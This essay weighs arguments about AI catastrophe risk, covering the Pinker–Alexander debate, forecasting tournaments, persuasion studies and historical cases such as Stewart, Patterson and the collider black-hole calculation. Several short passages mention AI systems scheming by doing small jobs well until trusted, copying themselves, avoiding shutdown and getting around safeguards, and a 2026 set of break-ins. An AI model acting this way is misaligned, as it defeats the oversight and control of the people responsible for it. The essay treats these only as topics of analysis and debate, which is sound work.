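Pinker opened his November essay with the extinction scene from "AI 2027", in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. He noted that Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, and that 2027, the year the scenario's authors had considered most likely, was about six weeks away. The remark about 2027 was a little unfair, because a hasty reader could take that year as the forecast date of extinction. But Pinker quoted the 2030 date himself and mentioned that the authors'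 median dates were later.

Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in which the novelist awards points to both men, puts the essay at about fifty pages. In Robbins's telling, Pinker again called intelligence a mechanism and "not an elixir". This doesn't contradict Alexander, who had said only that models keep improving across the board. It would be a good reply to someone who thought intelligence could do anything. Four days later, Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, interviewed Pinker about, among other things, what "superintelligence" means, so Pinker evidently still considered the definition important.

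The writer Mike Brock took up the same point in December, arguing that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence is a quantity. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test", and mentions a collection of some 70 expert definitions that don't quite agree. This is a fair reason to be wary of saying that a model is twice as intelligent as a person. It has less force against claims about particular abilities, such as planning or persuasion, which people can compare without agreeing on a definition of intelligence.

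Robbins's scorecard also records a more promising disagreement, one that could remain even if Pinker and Alexander agreed about how intelligent AI will become. Pinker considers AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people provide a form of insurance against danger, while Alexander expects people to hand over control. Hanania had taken a similar approach in *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, an email discussion with Pinker that followed an article on diminishing returns to intelligence. If each gain in intelligence brings less influence than the one before, machines could become much cleverer than people without becoming much more powerful.

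The two sides engaged each other on whether abilities rise together, and Alexander had the better evidence. They made less progress on how far intelligence leads to power, which matters more to the AI risk argument. Robbins thought they agreed that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. A satire is a poor record of anyone's views, but it is striking that a reader could finish two such long pieces and find so little disagreement about what to do.

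### "AI as Normal Technology"

In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor began their argument with AI's power rather than its intelligence. They argued that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it.

Their argument separates four stages that people often treat as one: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, customers adopt the products, and organizations rearrange their work around them. Faster invention doesn't make the later stages equally fast. Factories, for example, gained little from electric power for decades, because their owners first had to abandon layouts designed around a single steam engine and give each machine its own motor.

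Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that a more intelligent system would automatically win a struggle with people. They argue that people became powerful by using technology and will use AI in the same way. They predict that AI will not greatly outperform trained people at forecasting events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. To keep AI under control, they propose methods familiar from engineering and computer security, such as monitoring AI systems, restricting their access and building in ways to stop them. They also argue that a system which badly misread its instructions would fail at small jobs long before anyone gave it an important one.

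Proponents of the catastrophe arguments can answer that a scheming system would do small jobs well until it had an important one. A careful rebuttal should produce specific disagreements like this. The two sides disagree about what tests and safeguards can detect, and they can pursue that question without defining superintelligence.

Alexander replied for the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", in a July 2025 essay called "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology". He argued that people were already adopting AI much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's history suggested, with doctors and lawyers using chatbots before their institutions had decided whether to allow it. He also doubted that safeguards alone could hold a system much more capable than their designers. Finally, he argued that a company using AI to speed up its own research would not have to wait for the rest of the economy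 to adopt AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer him point by point, but in November 2025 they published a joint statement with members of the "AI 2027" team in the magazine *Asterisk*. Both sides agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds what they called strong AGI, which would not be normal if it were built and deployed soon. They also agreed that strong AGI may not arrive this decade, that nobody has solved alignment, and that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure or make important decisions. Both sides thought a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

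The agreement is real, but much of it is conditional. Suppose, for illustration, that both sides thought strong AGI would bring a 30% chance of catastrophe if it arrived within ten years. If one side gave that arrival an 80% chance and the other gave it 10%, they would put the danger at 24% and 3%. They could sign the same statement about strong AGI and still differ by a factor of eight. (Narayanan and Kapoor might well reject the 30% too.)

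Writing a joint statement seems to have worked better than exchanging essays because each side had to accept how the other described its view. The participants could also recommend the same policies for different reasons. Someone who expects strong AGI in five years wants companies to report what they are doing internally, and someone who doubts it may want the same reports to find out who is right.

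### Paying people to persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried to bring the sides together by offering money for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various dangers, including AI. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning.

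After months of discussion, the AI experts and superforecasters had mostly failed to persuade each other. At the end, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

One possible explanation was that the participants had never focused on why they disagreed. In 2023 the institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which opponents agree beforehand on what to examine and how. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read material the other side recommended, discussed it and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates.

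The median worried participant started with a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and ended with 20%. The median sceptic went from 0.1% to 0.12%. The gap in percentage points narrowed by about a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group's median fell, but it remained very large.

The best crux they found was whether, by 2030, an organization such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of roughly 20.

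Resolving even a good crux may not bring two people's estimates closer together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 20% and thinks there is an even chance that the evaluators will find these abilities. They would move to 26% if the evaluators did and 14% if they didn't. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% gives the discovery a 10% chance, and would move to 1% if it happened and 0.02% if it didn't. If the evaluators find the abilities, the gap grows from about 20 percentage points to 25, even though the sceptic's estimate has risen about eightfold.

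The participants' forecasts were much closer over the very long run. Asked about the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, compared with 40% for the median worried participant. This question covered more outcomes than the one about 2100, so the sceptics were not simply predicting the same disaster at a later date. Still, part of the dispute was clearly about speed. The institute concluded that misunderstanding explained little of the disagreement. The two groups had different general views on how quickly the world changes and how much evidence a claim about extinction needs.

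### What later events settled

The 2022 tournament also included questions about near-term progress, so some of its forecasts can now be checked. Both groups underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance of winning the Mathematical Olympiad gold that it later won, and experts gave it 8.6%. When the institute reviewed the forecasts in 2025, it found no clear difference in overall accuracy between superforecasters and experts, and no clear sign that the people most worried about extinction had better predicted the next few years. The experts' better forecasts about AI progress are therefore only slight evidence that they are also more accurate about catastrophe.

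The deadline for the question about copying and avoiding shutdown is still several years away. The break-ins of July 2026 are relevant to part of it, though surviving in another company's systems without help and gathering resources would be considerably harder than getting in. A sceptic who had thought such an escape very unlikely should still be more worried than before.

The institute's newer panel gave a median estimate of catastrophe five times as high for rapid progress as for slow progress, which lends some support to the idea that speed matters. Evidence about the pace of progress could therefore bring some people's views closer together even if nobody writes another rebuttal.

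### Audiences are easier to move

People who spend eight weeks on a subject or write fifty pages about it usually have a position to defend. Audiences have less at stake, and several small studies suggest they are more willing to change their minds.

| Occasion | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munk Debate, 2023 | Share agreeing that AI is an existential threat | 67% | 64% |
| AI Impacts, main round | Average estimate of the chance of doom | 24% | About 1.3 points higher |
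| Kestin and Soares, 2026 | Mean estimate of the chance of doom | 50.5% | 56.9% |

The Munk Debate, held in Toronto in June 2023, was the kind of event that Pinker later refused to join. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. LeCun and Mitchell won under the rules because their share of the audience vote rose by three percentage points, although almost two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them. The net change was small, though many more people may have switched in both directions. We also can't tell from the vote whether the audience responded to the arguments or to the speakers.

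AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a more controlled attempt. In four polls of about 570 people in total, the researchers asked members of the American public to estimate the chance that very advanced AI would lead to extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed each person one argument, and asked again.

In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments underneath. Of the 40 people whose answers the researchers reported, 21 lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. The researchers then removed the counterarguments for the main round of 500 people, in which 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them. So a few lines of rebuttal may be enough to turn a slight rise in worry into a fall.

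That result probably wasn't luck. If people who moved had been equally likely to go either way, a split as lopsided as 21 to seven would occur only about 1% of the time. But it still deserves some caution, because it compares separate polls rather than people randomly assigned to see counterarguments or not. The researchers also included a control "argument", which said only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music, and people rated it the third most compelling of the 11. Some of them were apparently judging how an argument sounded more than whether it supported the conclusion.

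The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, and a commenter had a good explanation. The argument was that experts give extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%, but respondents had started with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%, so learning the experts' view gave many of them a reason to become less worried.

Kestin and Soares found that opinion moved the opposite way, even though their audience heard objections. At the Harvard event, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and Kestin then questioned him for about 35, raising counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues. For instance, he asked whether language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. Afterwards, 29 people gave a higher estimate of the danger than before, six gave a lower one and 54 gave the same.

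The results may differ because Soares could answer each objection, while nobody answered the counterarguments in the AI Impacts poll. Another commenter on that poll suggested following every counterargument with a response, to see whether the direction changed again. If it did, the studies would mainly show that people lean towards whoever speaks last.

At Harvard, newcomers' views shifted most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine became more worried and none became less so. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none became more worried and two became less so. Two people are too few to show that experts respond differently, but we would expect smaller shifts among people who had heard the arguments before. The share who felt very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%. An hour with one side's advocate made people surer as well as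 more worried, which is a little troubling given how much had been said in reply elsewhere. Soares co-authored the study, and respondents had just listened to him, so some may have given the answer they thought he wanted.

### Would more rebuttals bring agreement?

More careful rebuttals would probably not resolve the disagreement between Pinker and Alexander, or between the worried and sceptical groups in the adversarial collaboration. These people had read the other side's best arguments, and their estimates still differed more than a hundredfold. Self-selection makes such groups hard to persuade, so a rebuttal may be right even if it doesn't change their minds.

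The researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys are a more promising audience, because most of them seem to hold their estimates loosely. They are more like the newcomers at Harvard than like Alexander. A good rebuttal could lower many of their estimates of the danger, and a good reply to it could raise many. If both appeared, the average estimate might hardly change, but more of the researchers would know why they hold their views.

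Researchers could test how rebuttals affect readers by randomly assigning people to read an AI risk argument alone, the argument with a careful rebuttal, or both with a proponent's answer. Each reader would estimate the risk immediately and again six months later, and name the premise they doubt. If adding the rebuttal and the answer didn't change the average estimate but led more readers to name the same premise, longer debates would be making the disagreement clearer. That would be useful because someone could then look for evidence about that premise.

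Pinker's suggestion of betting on checkable predictions would serve the same purpose, and he and Alexander already have something to bet on. Each could name an ability that matters for gaining power, such as running a large company without human help, and say when he expects AI to have it. The bet would make it harder for either man to claim in 2030 that events had gone as he expected, though it wouldn't settle whether such a system would turn on people.

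## What do past scientific warnings that were ignored teach?

Nobody can yet check who is right about AI catastrophe, but we know how some older warnings turned out. People worried about AI sometimes compare themselves to scientists who proved right after their colleagues ignored them. Doubters can reply with a long list of predicted disasters that never came. To learn from these cases, we need to ask whether experts answered or ignored each warning, and whether it was right.

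### Alice Stewart's critics

In 1956 Alice Stewart, a British physician, reported that X-raying a pregnant woman's abdomen seemed to raise her child's risk of dying of cancer. *Childhood cancer research in Oxford I* (Bithell, Draper and colleagues, 2018) describes how her team matched each child who had died of cancer with a healthy child of the same sex and similar age from the same area, and interviewed both mothers. In the main analysis of 1,299 pairs, 178 mothers of the children who died had received an abdominal X-ray during that pregnancy, compared with 93 mothers of the healthy children. The odds of a fatal cancer were about twice as high after an X-ray.

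Richard Doll, one of Britain's leading epidemiologists, argued with Stewart publicly and vehemently, though people often describe her as someone the medical establishment ignored. His main objection was that a bereaved mother might remember her pregnancy better than the mother of a healthy child. This was a serious objection, because if both groups had had equally many X-rays but the mothers of healthy children had forgotten about half of theirs, Stewart would have got the same figures.

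Stewart's team had checked the mothers' answers against medical records. *Childhood cancer after prenatal exposure to diagnostic X-ray examinations in Britain* (Mole, 1990) reports that the records confirmed about 64% of the X-rays that mothers reported and contradicted about 5%, both for the bereaved mothers and for the others. So the bereaved mothers weren't inventing more X-rays than the others, though this is weaker evidence about X-rays that the others had forgotten. The epidemiologist Brian MacMahon then found similar results in a hospital-based study that didn't rely on mothers' memories. Another study had failed to find the link, but it was too small to settle the question. Doll eventually accepted that the X-rays probably caused cancer.

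Meanwhile, British doctors had reduced fetuses' exposure to X-rays for a different reason. In the 1950s the geneticist Hermann Muller, a Nobel laureate, suggested that a fairly small increase in mutations could lead to human extinction. Fear of hereditary damage prompted the government to set up a committee on medical X-rays, whose reports didn't cite Stewart's papers. Doctors cut the radiation that fetuses received, and Mole found that the excess cancer deaths fell suddenly among children born from 1958 onwards. Later studies of the children of Japanese bomb survivors found no confirmed increase in mutations. So doctors reduced a danger that Stewart had correctly identified because they acted on a warning of extinction that now looks mistaken.

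### Lead and childbed fever

Clair Patterson, an American geochemist, is a better example than Stewart of a scientist who was ignored. While measuring the age of the Earth, he had learned how thoroughly lead contaminated everything, including his laboratory. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies, much of it from petrol. Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's main medical expert, had maintained for decades that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal and recommended publishing it, apparently because he expected it to discredit Patterson.

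Patterson lost research funding, and in 1971 the National Research Council left him off its panel on lead in the air. But he later showed that old Greenland ice and ancient skeletons contained far less lead than modern samples. The United States began to phase lead out of petrol in the 1970s, and by the early 1990s the average lead level in Americans' blood had fallen by more than three-quarters. The lack of warnings from other experts before Patterson was poor evidence that lead was safe, because few of them had studied it without industry funding.

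Critics both disputed and ignored Ignaz Semmelweis. In 1847 he noticed that doctors at a maternity clinic in Vienna were going straight from autopsies to deliveries, and he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The death rate among mothers fell from about 11% in 1846 to just over 1% in 1848. The Danish obstetrician Carl Levy replied that the tiny traces of matter on doctors' hands were unlikely to kill anyone, and that death rates had always gone up and down. Semmelweis did not publish a full account until 1861, and he called some of his opponents murderers. He also could not explain well how the disease spread, because germ theory came later.

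Levy's questions were reasonable, but washing hands took little effort, and doctors could have done it while they argued. This limits what we can learn from Semmelweis about AI, because slowing AI development would require much greater sacrifices.

### Wegener and Velikovsky

A detailed reply can also be correct without refuting the claim it answers. From 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener argued that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. This was a minority claim, though not a warning. Geologists answered him at length, including at a 1926 symposium in New York where most of the contributors were critical. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that the forces Wegener proposed were far too weak to move continents.

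Jeffreys was right that the forces Wegener proposed were too weak to move continents. Wegener also thought Greenland was moving many metres a year, when it moves a few centimetres. But the continents do move, and nobody understood why until geologists studied the sea floor in the 1950s and 1960s. Wegener's critics might have done better to separate his evidence that the continents had moved, which included matching fossils and rocks on both sides of the Atlantic, from his explanation of how. Similarly, a critic could refute one proposed route to AI catastrophe without ruling out the others.

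In *Worlds in Collision* (1950), the psychoanalyst Immanuel Velikovsky wrongly claimed that Venus had left Jupiter as a comet and nearly hit the Earth about 3,500 years ago. Some astronomers attacked the book before reading it, and scientists threatened to boycott its publisher's textbooks. Although the book was a bestseller, the publisher handed it to another company within two months. Many of Velikovsky's admirers took the threatened boycott as a sign that scientists had no answer.

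In 1974 Carl Sagan and others finally debated Velikovsky at a scientific meeting. Velikovsky's admirers stressed that he had correctly predicted a hot Venus, and Sagan pointed out that an astronomer had done so in 1940, for a better reason. But Sagan also made mistakes. For example, he calculated the odds against several collisions as if they were independent, although one near miss could make another more likely. Velikovsky was still wrong, so a poor argument in a detailed reply is only weak evidence for the claim under attack, and so is early scorn for that claim.

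### Could a bomb ignite the air?

Physicists have twice used calculations to answer a claim about the end of the world. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might set off a nuclear reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, later recalled thinking it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). The project's physicists soon concluded that such a reaction couldn't happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller explained why in a report dated August 1946.

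Air is mostly nitrogen. When two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, they can react and release energy. This heats the surrounding air and may make other nuclei react. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. Very hot air loses energy mainly because its electrons give off radiation as they pass nuclei, and this radiation escapes through the transparent air beyond.

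Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei react when they collide, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed the nuclei would react whenever they touched and would always release a large amount of energy. Even then, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was uncomfortably small at around 100 billion degrees, where the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains.

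"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" gave two further reasons not to worry. No bomb then planned could heat enough air to the temperature a runaway reaction would need. And in a very large fireball, escaping radiation would collide with electrons and carry off more of their energy, which would stop the reaction however big the bomb was. Only the second reason would still hold if someone built a much bigger bomb. People who say that AI is safe because current systems aren't capable enough are giving the first kind of reason.

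Konopinski, Marvin and Teller recommended further work because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. At the first bomb test in July 1945, Enrico Fermi reportedly took joking bets on whether the explosion would destroy the world. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog quotes James Conant, who saw the flash and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

The physicists had an answer that summer, but the whole project was secret, so an outsider who found no published rebuttal could have wrongly concluded that none existed. AI companies also keep much of their research private, so some may have better answers, or more serious concerns, than they have published.

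### Could a collider make a black hole that ate the Earth?

Before the Large Hadron Collider opened near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that its collisions would create tiny black holes that would swallow the planet. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) replied to this fear in about 90 pages. The collider could make black holes only if space has extra dimensions of a certain kind. Even then, theory predicts that the black holes would evaporate in about 10<sup>−27</sup> seconds. Giddings and Mangano considered this prediction very well supported but assumed, for the sake of argument, that it was false.

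Physicists already had another reassuring argument. Cosmic rays hit the Earth with more energy than the collider can produce, and the Earth is still here. But Giddings and Mangano saw a gap in it. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be travelling so fast that it might pass straight through the planet, while a slow one made in the collider might stay and grow. The gap exists only for neutral black holes, because electrically charged ones would stop inside the Earth even at that speed.

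They closed the gap by dividing the possibilities into two groups. In theories with extra dimensions, gravity is unusually strong over very short distances and becomes normal beyond some crossover distance.

- If the crossover distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies.
- If it is greater than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would already have made black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars. These stars are dense enough to stop the black holes, which would then have destroyed them. Astronomers see many such stars that are at least a billion years old.

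Every possible distance falls into at least one group, and distances between 1.5 and 20 nanometres fall into both. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars, so correcting either assumption should make the case for safety stronger. Mangano worked at CERN, which built the collider, and had an obvious interest in a reassuring answer, but other physicists could check each step.

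A risk calculation can contain a mistake. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 10,000 chance that it is badly wrong, in which case the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The total chance is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated figure. The philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues made this point about the Large Hadron Collider in 2008. In 1954, a hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in its fuel.

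The black hole paper shows that experts with a project to defend will sometimes write a very long reply to a claim they find far-fetched. AI companies also have projects to defend, and much more money than a physics laboratory. Their failure to publish a similar reply would be rather damaging if a comparable calculation were possible for AI.

### Why AI has no such calculation

Both calculations start from laws that hold regardless of the details. Energy has to balance in a fireball, so physicists could assume the worst about every unknown and still get a safe answer. We have no similar law for how much power a machine can gain from a given amount of intelligence, or for which goals training will produce.

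Exaggerating the unknowns doesn't work for AI either. A sceptic who assumes that a machine can persuade anyone and break into anything has more or less assumed that it can take over. If the sceptic assumes less, a proponent can ask why a cleverer machine would have that limit. A machine with bad goals might also look for ways around safeguards, which nitrogen and black holes don't do.

The collider's defenders also had a natural experiment, since cosmic rays had been bombarding stars for billions of years. Nobody has found a place where superhuman machines have long existed alongside less intelligent beings.

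Proponents can't calculate the danger this way either. The probabilities in Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI were his own judgements, and his reviewers gave very different estimates. If nobody can do the calculation, regardless of whether AI is dangerous or safe, then its absence is almost no evidence for either side.

Critics could still answer part of the argument by testing, for example, whether a particular AI system can copy itself to another computer and pay for its own upkeep. A clear failure would be good evidence about that system, but critics would have to repeat the test for each new one.

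### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Famous cases can't show how often warnings are right, so some researchers have tried to collect cases systematically. Hansen and Tickner's chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms* examines 88 cases in which someone had claimed that governments regulated a health or environmental risk unnecessarily. Only four met their definition of a false alarm. About a third were real risks, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain.

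The four cases were swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a maize disease. In 1976, a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at a US Army base and killed one of them. Many scientists expected an epidemic like that of 1918, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine before it became clear that no epidemic was coming, and some died from its side effects. One dissenter on the advisory committee had wanted to wait, and suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. The other experts ignored this suggestion, and the minutes show no real discussion of it.

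Hansen and Tickner judged only four of 88 cases to be false alarms, and they conclude that people worry too much about false alarms. But their figure doesn't measure how often warnings prove false, because they drew the cases from a list of complaints about regulation, most of which came from a few books. They also called a case a false alarm only if there was high confidence that the risk was absent, which scientists can seldom provide. They admit that other researchers might classify the cases differently.

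A bigger problem for our purposes is that they counted a false alarm only if a government had acted on it. This excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which began with a 1998 study of 12 children. Researchers responded with a series of large studies and found no link, while health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. The definition also excludes the supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer. We would need to count these cases to learn what usually follows when authorities don't act on a warning.

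### A test for true warnings

Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, who had both worked on the US National Security Council, tried to identify true warnings in advance. Their book *Warnings* (2017) uses the name Cassandra, after the prophet in Greek myth, for a person who gives a true warning and is not believed. They propose 24 factors to weigh by judgement and not by formula, according to Garber's (2017) review of the book, *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*. The factors fall into four groups: the warning, the people who must act on it, the person who gives it and the critics.

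Clarke told Big Think that the person giving the warning matters most. He described a true Cassandra as a recognized expert who relies on data, has usually never predicted a disaster before and feels a duty to speak. According to MIT News, he told an audience at MIT that such people ask other experts to prove them wrong. He also asks whether critics dispute the data or just reject the warning out of hand.

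It is sensible to ask whether critics engaged with the evidence, but the answer doesn't reliably show who was right. Velikovsky's first critics rejected him out of hand and were right, while Doll disputed Stewart's data and was wrong. Other factors, such as whether the disaster has happened before and whether anyone is clearly responsible for preventing it, help explain why people ignore a warning. They don't help much in deciding whether it is true. An alien invasion, for example, has never happened and nobody is clearly responsible for preventing one, but neither fact makes a warning about one more believable.

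The book includes a chapter on AI, with Eliezer Yudkowsky as the possible Cassandra. In another Big Think interview, Clarke said he had at first opposed including AI because he thought people could always unplug a computer. Eddy persuaded him by pointing out that Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were worried. None of them was an AI researcher, so their worry was an odd reason to include AI in a book about listening to experts. In an article based on the book, Clarke and Eddy leave open whether Yudkowsky is a modern Cassandra.

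Yudkowsky only partly fits their template. He feels a strong duty to warn people, and many critics have dismissed him without addressing his argument. But in 2017 he had a theoretical argument rather than measurements like Stewart's or Patterson's, and few AI researchers regarded him as a leading expert. Some of the field's most respected scientists have since given similar warnings, so the warning would score better on expertise today.

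The most useful criticism of the template is *Book review* (2018) by Bayesian Investor, who chooses stocks for a living. The book praises someone who correctly warned that Citigroup was near collapse, but Bayesian Investor notes that thousands of equally competent people issue warnings about companies, and ignores most of them because the true warnings look so much like the false ones. Applied to Bernard Madoff's fraud, the book's criteria would have given a true warning fairly low priority. For several other warnings, the result was mostly "maybe". The AI chapter also says that nearly every expert in the field expected an intelligence explosion within 70 years, when fewer than half did.

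### The warnings people forget

Clarke says in *Cultivating Cassandras*, an article in The Pennsylvania Gazette, that the project began when he noticed how often an investigation after a disaster finds an expert who had foreseen it. An investigator who starts from disasters will find only warnings that came true. One reader of the article imagined starting a blog for every large city and predicting an economic crash in each. A few of the predictions would come true, but the blogger would deserve no credit for them.

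Suppose experts ignore 1,000 warnings, of which 20 are right. Later generations remember 90% of the right ones, because of the harm that followed, and only 2% of the wrong ones. They will remember 18 right warnings and about 20 wrong ones. Nearly half of the ignored warnings they know about will have been right, although only 2% of all the ignored warnings were.

The cases in this section have the same defect, since someone remembered all of them.

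| Claim | What critics did | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Stewart, on X-rays in pregnancy | Disputed it in detail | Yes |
| Patterson, on lead | Mostly dismissed it and shut him out | Yes |
| Semmelweis, on washing hands | Some disputed it and others ignored it | Yes, though his explanation was incomplete |
| Wegener, on moving continents | Disputed it in detail | Yes, though his explanation was wrong |
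| Velikovsky, on Venus | Dismissed it, then answered in detail | No |
| Muller, on extinction through mutation | Mostly took it seriously | Apparently not |
| The vaccine and autism | Answered it with large studies | No |
| A bomb igniting the atmosphere | Answered it with a calculation | No |
| The collider and black holes | Answered it with a calculation | No |

The table shows that experts have answered both true and false claims in detail, and have dismissed both kinds too. It can't show how often ignored warnings turn out to be right, and neither can Hansen and Tickner's review or Clarke and Eddy's book. Patterson is the only person in the table who was right and whom critics mostly dismissed, and one case is too few to generalize from. Most warnings that experts ignore are probably wrong, since there are so many of them, but nobody has counted.

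A researcher could count ignored warnings by listing warnings as people make them. They could, for example, list every letter to a medical journal in the 1960s that predicted a serious new harm, then record who replied and what happened over the next 50 years. The results would also depend on the date of the count. *Scientific Dissent* describes how many biologists accepted Darwin's theory of natural selection at first, doubted it around 1900 and accepted it again after new work in genetics. Someone counting in 1900 might have classed his theory as a failure.

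Even a complete list would tell us little about extinction. If a warning of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so historians can only study extinction warnings that have failed or are still undecided. The failure of all such warnings so far is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks. Warnings about smaller disasters are better evidence because people survive to check them, but those disasters are much less like the one people fear from AI.
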